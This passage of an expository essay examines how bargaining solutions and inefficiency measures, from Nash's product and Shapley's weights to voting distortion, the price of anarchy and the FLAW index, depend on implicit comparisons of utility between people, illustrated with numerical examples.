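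Nash derived the product from four conditions, which Roth and Malouf list in *Shared information in bargaining*. Changing the zero or unit of either person's utility scale must not change which agreement is selected. The agreement must be on the Pareto frontier. If the two people's positions are symmetric, they must gain equally. Finally, removing other agreements must not change the selection if the disagreement point stays the same, which is the bargaining version of IIA. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, showed that we can replace the Pareto condition with the requirement that both people do better than at the disagreement point.

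We can see how the conditions lead to M by dividing Ann's utilities by 6 and Ben's by 3, which turns A into (1.67, 0), M into (1, 1) and B into (0, 1.67). All three belong to the larger set of all pairs of gains that add up to 2 or less. If all of those pairs were possible, Ann's and Ben's positions would be symmetric, so they would have to agree on (1, 1). Removing the pairs that are not possible leaves (1, 1) in place, so by IIA they still agree on it. Calling the larger set symmetric introduces the comparison between Ann and Ben, because the set is symmetric only on scales where one of Ben's original units counts as much as two of Ann's.

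Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution does not satisfy IIA, but it avoids a feature of Nash's that many people dislike. Suppose Ann and Ben can also agree on N, which is worth 10 to her and 2.8 to him. Whatever utility Ann gets, Ben can now have at least as much as before. Yet the Nash solution moves from M to N, and his utility falls from 3 to 2.8. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to a lottery with a 69% chance of N and a 31% chance of B, which is worth 6.94 to Ann and 3.47 to Ben, so both benefit. But compared with N, Ann loses 3.06 so that Ben can gain 0.67.

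### The weights behind an agreement

The numbers 1/6 and 1/3 are welfare weights. At M, Ann's weighted gain is 6 × 1/6 = 1 and Ben's is 3 × 1/3 = 1, for a total of 2. The total is 1.67 at both A and B. M therefore divides the weighted gains equally and maximizes their sum.

*Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, by the game theorist Lloyd Shapley (1967), made this pair of properties into a general test. An outcome is acceptable as the value of a game only if some set of scaling factors for people's utilities makes it both equitable and efficient. With two people, the outcome is equitable if the scaled gains are equal, and efficient if their sum is the largest available. With more people, a fair share also depends on what smaller groups could achieve by themselves.

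Each requirement is easy to meet alone. We can make the weighted gains equal at any agreement by dividing each person's gain by itself. For example, an even lottery between M and B is worth (3, 4), so weights of 1/3 and 1/4 make both weighted gains 1. But the lottery then totals 2 and M totals 2.75, so the lottery is not efficient with those weights. Efficiency alone would allow M with any k from 4/3 to 3. The two requirements together allow only M with a k of 2.

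For two people, the agreement that passes Shapley's test is always the Nash solution. When each person's weight is 1 divided by their gain, adding 1% to either gain adds the same amount to the weighted total. If another agreement had a larger total, shifting a little probability towards it would raise one person's gain by a larger percentage than it lowered the other's, and the product of the gains would rise. At (3, 4), for example, shifting 1% of the probability to M raises Ann's gain by 1% and lowers Ben's by 0.25%. No such shift exists at the Nash solution, because it already has the largest product.

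In *Utility comparison and the theory of games* (reprinted 1988), Shapley calls interpersonal comparison a "nonbasic, derivative concept" that is implicit in the solution, so he does not treat the weights as measurements made before bargaining. He also shows that a bargaining theory needs more than each person's ranking of the outcomes. Suppose Ann and Ben divide a cake and each scores an outcome by their share of it. If we square Ann's score and replace Ben's score t with 1 − (1 − t)², their rankings are unchanged, and the possible pairs of scores are still all those that add up to 1. A solution that uses only rankings must therefore select the same pair of scores as before. But the pair (0.25, 0.75), which used to mean a quarter of the cake for Ann, now means half. The only pairs that still represent the same division are those that give one person the whole cake.

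The economist Menahem Yaari connected Shapley's test to theories of justice in *Rawls, Edgeworth, Shapley, Nash* (1981). Edgeworth represents utilitarians, who want the largest sum, and the philosopher John Rawls represents those who give priority to the worst off. With weights of 1/6 and 1/3, both would choose M, because it has the largest sum of weighted gains and the highest minimum weighted gain.

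This reconciles the two theories only for someone who accepts the weights, and neither side has much reason to. A utilitarian wants a weight that reflects how much good a unit of Ben's utility does, but 1/3 reflects how much he gains from the agreement, and the weight shrinks as he gains more. Not every bargaining solution gives equal gains and the highest total at the same rate. With N available, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Ann and Ben equal gains if k is 2, but at that rate the total is 13.9, compared with 15.6 at N.

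### Should a better fallback earn a larger weight?

Suppose someone makes Ben an offer that raises his fallback to 2, while Ann's stays at 0. Ben now gains only 1 from M, so the product of the gains at M is 6. A lottery with a 75% chance of M and a 25% chance of B is worth (4.5, 3.5), which gives gains of 4.5 and 1.5 and the largest available product, 6.75. The weights are now in the ratio 1/4.5 to 1/1.5, so the implied rate changes from 1:2 to 1:3. At this rate M, B and all lotteries between them have the same total, but only the 75% lottery gives Ann and Ben equal weighted gains.

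The reverse happens if Ann can threaten Ben. Suppose she can make his fallback −3 at no cost to herself.

| Ben's fallback | Nash solution | Utilities (Ann, Ben) | Implied k |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 75% M, 25% A | (7, 2.25) | 4/3 |
| 0 | M | (6, 3) | 2 |
| 2 | 75% M, 25% B | (4.5, 3.5) | 3 |

Neither Ann's nor Ben's preferences among A, M and B change from row to row. Ben's weight changes only because he has more or less to lose if the talks fail. This makes sense in a prediction, since people who can walk away usually get better terms. But such a weight is hard to defend ethically, because it counts a person's gains for less when he badly needs an agreement. Rawls objected to Nash's solution for this reason, writing that giving to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice.

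Binmore, in *Gauthier and Nash*, is more willing to let power matter. He opens with Machiavelli's advice to study power as it is, and he wants to defend a version of Rawls's egalitarian conclusion for people constrained only by rational self-interest. This has a sound basis, since people are likely to abandon an arrangement that leaves them worse off than they would be without it. But it only shows that Ben must get at least 2. M already gives him 3, so this minimum does not explain why he should get 3.5.

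Philosophers who want to derive justice from bargaining do not have to adopt Nash's solution. David Gauthier's *Bargaining and Justice* (1985) uses the theory of rational bargaining to formulate principles of justice, but rejects Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

Judging fairness may also require more information than utilities and fallbacks. Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, asked people how to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados between Jones and Smith. Jones's body extracts 100 milligrams of a vitamin from each grapefruit and none from avocados, while Smith's extracts 50 milligrams from each fruit of either kind. Both care only about the vitamin. If the fallback is nothing, the Nash solution gives Jones all the grapefruit and Smith all the avocados, so Jones gets 1,200 milligrams and Smith 600. But 82% of respondents gave Jones 8 grapefruit and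 Smith everything else, so that each gets 800 milligrams.

In another version, the numbers described how much Jones and Smith liked the fruit, measured by what they would pay. Only 28% equalised the benefit, and 35% chose the Nash division. Most respondents seem to have thought equality mattered more for needs than for tastes. A bargaining solution gives the same division in both cases if the numbers are the same.

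### Other points to measure from

We could avoid the influence of outside offers and threats by measuring gains from something other than the fallback. In *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, Nakamura and Kaneko (1979) assume that there is an "origin", an outcome that is among the worst for everybody, such as the death of all members of society (an example quoted by Gonczarowski and Segev). Nakamura and Kaneko rank all the options by the product of people's gains over the origin, instead of selecting a single agreement.

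Ben can't improve his position in this ranking by finding a better offer, but his weight still depends on how he feels about the origin. Suppose the origin is a catastrophe worth −90 to Ann and −45 to Ben. The products are 4,500 for A, 4,608 for M and 4,500 for B, so M ranks first. If the catastrophe is worth only −15 to Ben, the products are 1,500, 1,728 and 1,800, and B ranks first. A 0–1 range that includes a catastrophe has the same problem.

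In another 1977 paper, Alvin Roth varied Nash's IIA by changing which reference points must stay fixed when agreements are removed, as Gonczarowski and Segev explain. If only the disagreement point must stay fixed, the result is Nash's solution. If the *ideal point*, which combines Ann's best utility with Ben's best, must also stay fixed, the result is Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution.

Roth also introduced the *point of minimal expectations*, which gives each person the utility they would get from the other's favourite. Ann gets 0 from Ben's favourite, B, and Ben gets 0 from Ann's favourite, A, so the point is (0, 0) even if Ben has an outside offer worth 2. Nash's argument still works with this point in place of the fallback, so the solution is M and k is 2.

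But the menu now influences the outcome as the fallback did. Suppose it gains an option worth −10 to Ann and 5.1 to Ben. Ben likes this option only slightly more than B, but it becomes his favourite, so the point of minimal expectations falls to (−10, 0). The product is then largest at a lottery between M and B worth (2.5, 4.17), which gives Ann 3.5 less than before, and k rises to 3. For their index of inefficiency, Gonczarowski and Segev use a version of IIA that holds both the point of minimal expectations and the ideal point fixed, which Roth did not consider.

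Nash's IIA cannot hold without a disagreement point, as the LessWrong post *No independence of irrelevant alternatives* concludes despite calling that point ugly. Suppose Ann prefers A, Ben prefers B, and the only possible agreements are lotteries between the two outcomes. After rescaling, Ann's and Ben's positions are symmetric, so they should agree on a fair coin toss. If we remove every lottery that gives B more than a 50% chance, the remaining problem is identical to the original after rescaling. They should therefore agree on the midpoint again, which is now a 75% chance of A. But the coin toss is still available, so IIA requires them to stay with it.

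Vartiainen (2007), in *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome*, instead lets the problem determine the reference point. He extends Nash's conditions to rules that select an agreement and a reference point together, and finds that the only rule satisfying them selects the pair with the largest product of gains. For A, M, B and the lotteries over them, it selects M as the agreement and a fair coin toss between A and B as the reference point. M gives Ann 1 more than the coin toss and Ben 0.5 more, so k is again 2.

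### Can a lottery be better than everything it might lead to?

Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, asks whether a bargaining solution could be the favourite of an arbitrator who obeys the vNM conditions, and derives two requirements. *No benefit of randomisation* requires that if the solution selects an agreement when lotteries are impossible, it must still select it, perhaps among others, when they become possible. *Convexity* requires that if the solution selects two agreements when lotteries are possible, it must also select every lottery between them.

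With Ben's fallback at 2, Nash's solution violates the first requirement. Ben would reject A, so without lotteries the Nash solution is M, with a product of 6, rather than B, with a product of 0. With lotteries, it is the 75–25 lottery between M and B. An arbitrator with vNM preferences who likes M at least as much as B cannot prefer a mixture of the two to M, because the mixture's utility lies between theirs. Peitler shows that a standard extension of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to problems without lotteries fails in the same way.

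He then adds conditions that resemble Nash's. Units must not matter, the agreement must be on the Pareto frontier, and a symmetric problem must have a symmetric set of solutions. He also weakens IIA, so that removing agreements has to leave the selection unchanged only when everyone's best possible utility stays the same. Only the *relative utilitarian bargaining solution* meets all of these conditions. It divides each person's gain over the fallback by the largest gain they could get, and maximises the sum of these fractions. When relative utilitarianism is used as a social ranking, it sets each person's zero at their worst option instead of the fallback.

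When both fallbacks are 0, M is worth (0.6, 0.6) on this scale. To see why the conditions select it, we can start with a problem whose possible outcomes are (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1). By symmetry and the Pareto condition, the solution must select both of the last two. If lotteries over these outcomes are allowed, it must still select both, and by convexity it must select every mixture of them, including (0.6, 0.6). Ann and Ben's possible agreements all give them utilities that sum to at most 1.2, so they lie within the set these lotteries produce. Removing the other outcomes changes neither person's highest utility, so by weak IIA the solution for Ann and Ben is M.

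Symmetry sets the exchange rate here, as it does in Nash's argument. Anyone who treats (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1) alike has already counted Ann's largest gain as equal to Ben's. Peitler says that we can meaningfully compare how well off people are relative to their best possible outcome. That claim needs the same moral premise as range normalisation.

The fallback still affects the rate, but the result is less sensitive to it here. If Ben's fallback is 2, Ann can gain at most 7.33, from a lottery between A and M that leaves Ben with exactly 2, and Ben can gain at most 3. The implied k is then about 2.4, and M remains the solution. B would tie with M only if Ben's fallback rose to 3, the amount M gives him. Peitler adds a fixed weight for each person to handle applications where one side has more bargaining power.

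Peitler also designs a procedure for an arbitrator who doesn't know people's utilities, provided that they know each other's. Each person proposes an agreement and states a probability for everyone, as a claim about how good the agreement is for them. If all the proposals are identical, the arbitrator carries them out. Suppose instead that Ann proposes M with claims of 0.6 for each, and Ben proposes B with claims of 0.3 for her and 1 for himself. His claims have the larger sum, so the arbitrator tests B. Ann can accept B, which is worth 0 to her, or take a 30% chance of choosing whatever she likes, with the fallback otherwise. She takes the chance and would choose A, so Ben gets 0 instead of the 0.6 he would have had from M. Exaggeration fails because the other person can reject the agreement and take the chance that the exaggerator claimed it was worth to her.

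### The coin toss

The case for randomising goes back to Diamond's example of twins with equal claims to one indivisible item. If lotteries are possible, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions require a coin toss. Relative utilitarian bargaining permits a coin toss, but also permits giving the item directly to either twin.

Peitler replies that the coin toss appeals to us for irrelevant reasons. If people care about the procedure, losing a public coin toss may hurt them less than being passed over. The toss then gives them more utility, and a vNM arbitrator can prefer it. A coin toss also breaks ties and stops a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend. Peitler asks us to set these reasons aside by imagining an unbiased arbitrator who tosses the coin in secret for people who care only about who gets the item.

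He then supposes that the randomising device destroys the item with probability c and otherwise gives it to either person with equal probability. Handing over the item directly gives one person nothing, so the product of the gains is 0, while the device gives both people some chance of getting it. Nash's solution therefore selects the device even if c is 99%, and so does Kalai and Smorodinsky's. The relative utilitarian solution does not select the device if c is above 0.

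A device that almost always destroys the item is a poor way to be fair, which is a serious objection to both older solutions. It is a weaker objection to Diamond, who does not need to maximise a product. Someone could accept a 1% risk of losing the item to give both people an equal chance, but refuse a 99% risk. Peitler's arbitrator must refuse even the 1% risk, including when the two people's claims are equal. Anyone who thinks each person is owed a chance, whether or not that person ever learns of it, will find this too strict.

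## What do the usual measures of inefficiency assume?

We can rank one outcome below another without knowing how much worse it is. Computer scientists and economists often want to know the size of the loss, for instance to decide whether a simple procedure is good enough. They usually express it as a ratio of total utilities, which requires stronger assumptions about the utility scales than ranking outcomes by their sums does.

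### Selfish drivers

Suppose two roads lead from a suburb to a city. One always takes 60 minutes. The other takes 60 minutes if everyone uses it and proportionally less if fewer people do. The second road is never slower, so every driver takes it and needs 60 minutes. If half of them took the first road, that half would still need 60 minutes, but the other half would need only 30, for an average of 45. *Resource Augmentation* uses a network of this kind to introduce the *price of anarchy*, which is the total travel time at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total. (At an equilibrium, nobody gains by changing only their own choice.) Here it is 60/45, or 4/3.

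Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, proved that the ratio never exceeds 4/3 on any network where each road's travel time is a linear function of its traffic. If every road's time stayed at its equilibrium level, no other arrangement would have a lower total, because everyone is already on a quickest route. Another arrangement can therefore save time only by speeding up roads that lose traffic. Suppose a road takes ax + b minutes with x drivers, and its traffic falls from f to g. The remaining g drivers save a(f − g) minutes each, for a total of a(f − g)g. This is at most af²/4, which is no more than a quarter of the time that drivers spend on that road at equilibrium. So no arrangement can save more than a quarter of the total.

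The limit disappears if congestion can set in more abruptly. Suppose the second road's travel time is proportional to the 50th power of its traffic. Moving a tenth of the drivers to the first road would then cut the average time from 60 minutes to about 6. *Resource Augmentation* (2020) explains that the ratio can be arbitrarily large if nothing restricts how travel times depend on traffic.

The ratio is meaningful because minutes provide a common unit and a natural zero, but we can question both. Suppose an hour matters three times as much to half of the drivers as to the other half. Everyone still wants the quickest route, so the equilibrium is the same, with a weighted average travel time of (3 + 1)/2 = 2. The best arrangement puts the drivers in a hurry on the second road, which lowers the average to (3 × 0.5 + 1)/2 = 1.25, so the ratio is now 2/1.25 = 1.6. The theorem still holds for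 minutes, but the drivers lose more than it suggests.

The zero depends on where the journey starts. If everyone must first drive for an hour on an empty motorway, the average journey times are 120 and 105 minutes and the ratio is only 8/7, although drivers still waste the same 15 minutes on average.

### A ratio without a natural zero

Suppose Ann and Ben end up with A, where their 0–1 utilities sum to 1, when they could have had M, where they sum to 1.2. The best total is 1.2 times the actual one. Adding 9 to all of Ben's utilities doesn't change his preferences, but the totals become 10.2 and 10, and the ratio falls to 1.02. If we subtract 0.9 instead, the totals are 0.3 and 0.1, and the ratio is 3. We can make the ratio as large as we like by subtracting amounts closer and closer to 1.

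The difference between the totals is 0.2 every time, but the ratio depends on the zeros. Gonczarowski and Segev point out that dividing by the best total is therefore hard to justify when there is no natural reference point. The 0–1 scale supplies a zero, but that zero depends on the reference set. Adding the dominated option D raises the ratio for A from 1.2 to 1.75.

### Choosing from rankings alone

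Most voting rules use rankings, since people find it easier to rank options than to attach numbers to them. In 2006 Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein proposed measuring how much total utility can be lost by relying on rankings. The *distortion* of a voting rule is the largest possible ratio of the total utility of the best option to that of the option the rule selects, over all the utilities that fit the rankings.

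Without any convention about utilities, the distortion of a rule that selects a single option has no limit. If half the voters prefer x to y and the rule selects x, the other half may care a million times as much. Choosing uniformly at random among m options gives, in expectation, at least 1/m of the highest possible total utility, provided no utility is negative. No rule can guarantee more, because if m voters each have a different favourite, some favourite has at most a 1/m chance of being selected, and the voter who likes it may be the only one who cares about the outcome. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2022), in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*, call this case "degenerate" because a lottery that ignores the votes does as well as any rule.

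Researchers therefore normalise utilities. The most common convention is unit-sum, under which each person's utilities are at least 0 and add up to 1. Another is the 0–1 range. Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues (2026) proved in *Computational Aspects of Distortion* that, under unit-sum, the worst case always occurs when each person values their top few options equally and the rest at 0. Suppose we know only that Ann ranks the options A, M, B and Ben ranks them B, M, A. For each person, we need to check only the utilities (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), listed from their best option to their worst.

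| Choice | Distortion, unit-sum | Distortion, 0–1 range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 |
| M | No limit | No limit |
| Best lottery | 1.75 (A 3/7, M 1/7, B 3/7) | 1.5 (1/3 each) |

If we choose A under unit-sum, the worst case is that Ann doesn't care which option wins and Ben wants only B, so B totals 4/3 and A totals 1/3. On the 0–1 scale, Ann's favourite is always worth 1 to her, so A totals 1 and M at most 2. M has the largest sum on their actual 0–1 utilities, but it is the riskiest choice under either convention because it may be worth nothing to either of them. The convention changes both the size of the loss and which lottery is best.

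The gap between the conventions grows with the number of options. Plurality voting elects the option that the most voters rank first, so with n voters and m options, at least n/m voters rank the winner first. Under unit-sum, each of them values it at 1/m or more, so its total value is at least n/m². No option's total can exceed n, so the distortion is at most m², or 100 with ten options. On the 0–1 scale, each of them values it at 1, so its total is at least n/m and the distortion is at most m, or 10 with ten options.

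Other rules that elect a single winner cannot do much better. Suppose 800 voters face ten options, eight of which come first for 100 voters each. P comes second for 400 of the voters and Q for the other 400. If the rule elects P, it may have elected an option worth 0 to everybody. If it elects X, one of the eight, suppose X's supporters rank Q second. Under unit-sum, those 100 people may value all ten options at 0.1, and X may be worth 0 to everyone else, so X totals 10. But the 400 who rank P second may value it at 0.5, which gives P a total of 210, or 21 times as much. On the 0–1 scale, suppose nine options share the first places equally and everyone ranks the tenth second. If the rule elects the tenth, it may be worth nothing to anyone. If the rule elects one of the nine, everyone may value the tenth as much as their favourite, so the distortion is at least 9.

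Lotteries reduce the worst case to the order of √m under both conventions. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues found the first rule that achieves this. It uses a random committee of options that represents as many voters as possible.

Judging voting rules by their worst case also leads to odd conclusions. Suppose X, Y and Z each come first for a third of the voters, and everyone ranks P second. P wins the Borda count and beats each rival two to one, but any rule that elects P has unbounded distortion, because P may be worth 0 to everyone. In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Alipour and Goyal (2026) get a different result by assuming that rankings are noisy, so that the chance a voter ranks P above X depends on how much better or worse P is for that voter. In a large electorate, the rankings therefore carry information about strength of preference. Under this assumption, the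 Borda count's distortion has a limit that does not grow with the number of candidates, while plurality's can be much worse.

But this result also needs an exchange rate between people's utilities. The model depends only on each utility difference multiplied by a reliability parameter, which it assumes is the same for everyone. If Ben ranks more reliably than Ann, his votes look like those of someone who cares more. Assuming equal reliability therefore fixes the unit in much the same way as treating everyone's smallest noticeable difference as equal.

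Asking voters for numbers does not remove the comparison either. The survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) reports that about log² m numerical questions per voter are enough to keep the distortion below a constant, without normalising. But as with satisfaction ratings, the analyst must still assume that Ann's and Ben's numbers mean the same thing.

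### Distances in a shared space

A third convention places voters and candidates at points in one space, such as a political spectrum, and makes each voter's cost the distance to the winner. The voting rule uses the voters' rankings but has no access to the positions. Suppose half the voters prefer x, half prefer y, and the rule elects x. In the worst case, x's supporters stand midway between the candidates and y's supporters stand at y. If the candidates are 1 apart, the average cost is 3/4 for x and 1/4 for y, so the distortion is 3. In 2020 Vasilis Gkatzelis, Daniel Halpern and Nisarg Shah found a rule whose distortion never exceeds 3, however many candidates there are.

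Rules that use lotteries can achieve lower distortion. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule with a distortion of at most 2.1248, very close to the proven minimum of 2.1126. *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) proves that a lottery over just two candidates can always get below 3, though by a minute amount.

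| Assumption about utilities | Best rule with a single winner | Best rule with a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| None, except that they are not negative | No limit | m |
| Each person's utilities sum to 1 | Order of m² | Order of √m |
| Each person's utilities run from 0 to 1 | Between m − 1 and m | Order of √m |
| Costs are distances in one space | 3 | Between 2.1126 and 2.1248 |

The distances produce small ratios partly because they restrict who can care about what. In the example of the five kindergarten children, x gives four of them an extra toy and y saves the fifth child's life. Suppose the fifth child is at y, at a distance of 1 from x. The other four hardly care which option wins, so each must be about equally far from both, and therefore at least about 1/2 from each. If they are exactly halfway, the total cost is 3 for x and 2 for y, so letting the child die counts as only 1.5 times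 as bad as saving her. The four children's costs are nearly the same whichever option wins, and they shrink the ratio just as adding 9 to Ben's utilities did.

### Handing out items

Random serial dictatorship assigns n items to n people without using money. It puts the people in a random order, and each in turn takes their favourite remaining item. *Social welfare in one-sided matchings* (Filos-Ratsikas, Frederiksen and Zhang, 2014) proves that this method guarantees an expected total utility of the order of 1/√n of the best possible total, whether each person's utilities are scaled to sum to 1 or to run from 0 to 1. It also proves that no method that uses only rankings can guarantee a share of a higher order, and neither can any method under which no one can gain by lying.

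The guarantee is easiest to see on the 0–1 scale, where they show that it is enough to consider people who value every item at almost 0 or almost 1. Suppose there are 100 people, and the best assignment gives k of them an item worth 1. The first person to choose gets 1, so if k is 20 or less, the expected total is at least a twentieth of the best. If k is larger, consider those of the k who have not yet chosen and can still get their intended item. Each turn removes at most two people from this group, the person choosing and the person whose item they take, so after t turns the next person to choose is in the group with probability at least (k − 2t)/100. Adding these probabilities gives an expected total of at least k²/400, which is at least a twentieth of k.

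Later work changed the assumptions. *The Distortion of Prior-Independent b-Matching Mechanisms* (2026) assumes that values are drawn independently at random, instead of taking the worst case. For a broad class of distributions, its new method has a distortion of e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, and no method that uses only rankings can do better. Gonczarowski and Segev adapted the 2014 constructions to FLAW, their index of inefficiency.

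Random serial dictatorship does much worse when the aim is to minimize distances. Charikar, Haqi and colleagues (2026) show in *Sublinear Metric Distortion for Matching* that its distortion can be almost proportional to n. They also give a new method whose distortion grows only as about n^0.79.

One of their examples shows how one person's choice can displace everyone else. Four people stand on a line at 1, 2, 4 and 8, and there are items at 2, 4 and 8 and just to the left of 0. In the best assignment, the first person takes the item near 0 and the others take the items where they stand, for a total distance of 1. But if they choose from left to right, each of the first three finds the next person's item slightly closer than the one near 0. The last person must take the item near 0, and the total is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15. If we define each person's utility as 10 minus the distance, their preferences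 are the same, but the totals become 39 and 25, and the ratio between the two totals falls from 15 to 1.56.

### The price of fairness

The *price of fairness* is the largest possible total value divided by the largest total that a fair division can achieve. Suppose 100 people divide a piece of land, and each values the whole of it at 100. Ninety of them value every part equally. The other ten each value only one district, and each wants a different tenth of the land. The largest total is 1,000, reached by giving every district to the person who wants it. If a fair division must give each person at least a hundredth of what the whole is worth to them, the 90 need nine tenths of the land, which leaves each of the ten with a tenth of their district. The total is then 90 × 1 + 10 × 10 = 190, so the price of fairness is about 5.3.

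The totals depend on comparing utilities between people, although this fairness requirement does not. If the whole land is worth only 10 to each of the ten specialists, giving them their districts yields 100, the same as the fair division. The price of fairness then falls to 1, although the preferences and the set of fair divisions are unchanged. Anyone who cites the 5.3 as a reason to give up fairness must therefore first justify the scale behind it.

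### Which reasons for normalising hold?

Haris Aziz collects the usual defences of normalising utilities in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*. One is that results no longer depend on arbitrary units. This is true of every normalisation, so it cannot justify a particular one. The choice matters because unit-sum and the 0–1 range led to different recommended lotteries for Ann and Ben. Other defences are moral premises that one can reject, for example that everyone should have an equal say, or that what matters is how large a share of their best possible happiness people get.

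Normalising also prevents people from getting their way by multiplying all their reported utilities by a thousand, although smaller lies like Cara's can still help the person who tells them.

A utility between 0 and 1 can also represent the probability that a person will like an item. The total is then the expected number of satisfied people, which is a meaningful unit if satisfaction is all-or-nothing and counts equally for everyone. The defence works for such cases, but people usually like things to different degrees.

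Another reason given for normalising is that good bounds are hopeless without it. Aziz calls this reason somewhat "self-serving", and he is right, because a bad worst case may just reflect how little information rankings contain.

Aziz adds a stronger justification of his own. If an outcome achieves a fraction α of the best normalised total, no alternative can give everyone more than 1/α times their current utility, since its total would then exceed the best. This still holds if anyone's utilities are multiplied by a positive number, because the ratios between that person's utilities stay the same. So with 100 people, the bound for random serial dictatorship implies that no other assignment gives everyone more than 20 times their expected utility. This conclusion involves no comparison between one person's gains and another's.

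But it still needs a zero for each person. If Ann and Ben each have 1 and could each have 2, then α is 1/2, and adding 9 to both scales raises α to 10/11. The guarantee is also weak, because every outcome on the Pareto frontier satisfies it with α = 1, so it cannot distinguish between A, M and B.

### Measuring waste in goods

Gerard Debreu's *The Coefficient of Resource Utilization* (1951) measures inefficiency without needing units or zeros for utility. It calculates the smallest fraction of an economy's resources that would keep everyone as well off as they are now. In the example of apples and loaves, Ann mostly buys apples and Ben mostly buys bread. If each starts with 50 of both, they could trade until Ann has 75 apples and 25 loaves and Ben has the reverse, which each would like as much as 57 of both. About 88% of the apples and loaves (50/57), divided in the same proportions, would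 therefore keep them both as well off as before the trade. The coefficient is 0.88, so the original division wastes 12% of the resources.

The coefficient stays the same if we multiply Ben's utilities by 2, add 9 to them or take their square roots, because it depends only on whether each person is at least as well off as before. It also doesn't require a numeraire, since we compute it by shrinking the stocks of all goods in the same proportion. But every efficient division has a coefficient of 1, including one that gives Ann every apple and loaf and Ben nothing.

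## Can inefficiency be measured without an outside unit?

Debreu's coefficient can't distinguish between efficient outcomes, and ratios such as the price of anarchy need a unit and a zero from outside. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Gonczarowski and Segev propose an index that gives every option a number using only people's preferences over lotteries. They prove that only one index satisfies their six conditions, apart from the choice of a single overall unit. They call it the Frontier-normalised Loss in Average Welfare, or FLAW.

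### How to calculate it

We first find the best and the worst that each person could get from any option or lottery on the Pareto frontier. We set the worst to 0 and the best to 1, and rescale the person's other utilities to match. We then average the rescaled utilities of each option across people. An option's FLAW is the highest average that any option achieves, minus its own average:

FLAW(x) = max V − V(x), where V(x) = (1/n) × Σᵢ [uᵢ(x) − minᵢ] / [maxᵢ − minᵢ]

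Here n is the number of people, uᵢ is any vNM utility for person i, and minᵢ and maxᵢ are its lowest and highest values on the frontier. Doubling uᵢ doubles both the top and bottom of the fraction, and adding 9 to it changes neither, so it doesn't matter which vNM utility we start from. If someone is indifferent along the whole frontier, their range is zero and we can't divide by it. Gonczarowski and Segev leave out problems that include such a person.

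Each person's best outcome on the frontier is as good for them as their best on the whole menu, because any outcome that dominates their favourite is at least as good for them. So frontier normalisation differs from ordinary range normalisation only in where it sets each person's zero.

Suppose a menu contains A, M, B and the dominated option D, with utilities for Ann and Ben of (10, 0), (6, 3), (0, 5) and (−30, 0). On the frontier, Ann's utility runs from 0 to 10 and Ben's from 0 to 5. Rescaling both ranges to run from 0 to 1 gives (1, 0), (0.6, 0.6), (0, 1) and (−3, 0), with averages of 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and −1.5. M has the highest average, so FLAW, the shortfall from that average, is 0.1 for A, 0 for M, 0.1 for B and 2.1 for D.

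Moving from M to A raises Ann's utility by 0.4 of her range and lowers Ben's by 0.6 of his. The net loss of 0.2, averaged over the two people, gives A its score of 0.1. D's score exceeds 1 because D is far worse for Ann than anything on the frontier. Removing D from the menu doesn't change the scores of A, M and B. With the ordinary 0–1 range over the whole menu, by contrast, the losses for A, M and B would be 0.375, 0.125 and 0 with D available, and 0.1, 0 and 0.1 without it.

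### The six conditions

Gonczarowski and Segev define an index as a rule that gives a number, 0 or higher, to every option and lottery in every possible problem, where a higher number means a greater loss. A problem consists of a finite menu and the vNM preferences of two or more people. This definition excludes any evidence, other than choices among lotteries, about how much people care.

*Pareto monotonicity* requires that if nobody prefers y to x, y's inefficiency score is at least as high as x's, and strictly higher if somebody prefers x. *Anonymity* requires every score to stay the same when people trade preferences. *Feasibility* requires at least one option in each problem to score 0, so that the index measures how far an outcome falls short of what the group could have achieved.

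*Expected inefficiency* makes a lottery's score the average of its outcomes' scores, weighted by their probabilities. A coin toss between A and B scores 0.1, the same as A or B. Diamond's complaint about the twins applies here too, and Gonczarowski and Segev accept that their condition leaves fairness out, since they want to measure the overall loss and not how it falls on different people. They also give an example of an index that doesn't meet the condition. It averages the squares of people's shortfalls from their best outcomes, then subtracts the lowest average available. On that index A scores 0.34 and the coin toss scores 0.09, because the toss gives both Ann and Ben a chance.

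This version of *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA) applies when options leave the menu but each person's best option and worst outcome on the frontier, two of Roth's reference points, remain as good as before. The gap between the scores of any two remaining options must then stay the same. Most versions of IIA preserve only the order of options, but this one must also preserve the distances between them, because the index is meant to measure those distances. The condition applies if D leaves the menu but not if B leaves, because Ann's worst efficient outcome then rises from 0 to 6.

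*Population-size stability* applies when several groups face copies of the same problem, have no effect on each other, and are treated as one large group. The gap between giving every group x and giving every group y must then equal the gap between x and y for one group. An index that added up losses without dividing by the number of people would violate this, since two groups would lose twice as much as one.

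### Why only one index satisfies them

Pareto monotonicity and expected inefficiency together work much as Harsanyi's conditions do. Within any one problem, they make the index a constant minus a weighted sum of people's vNM utilities, with positive weights. Feasibility fixes the constant, since the option with the largest weighted sum must score 0. The weights can still differ from problem to problem. For example, an index that weighted Ben's original utilities four times as heavily as Ann's in this problem would score B at 0 and satisfy all three conditions.

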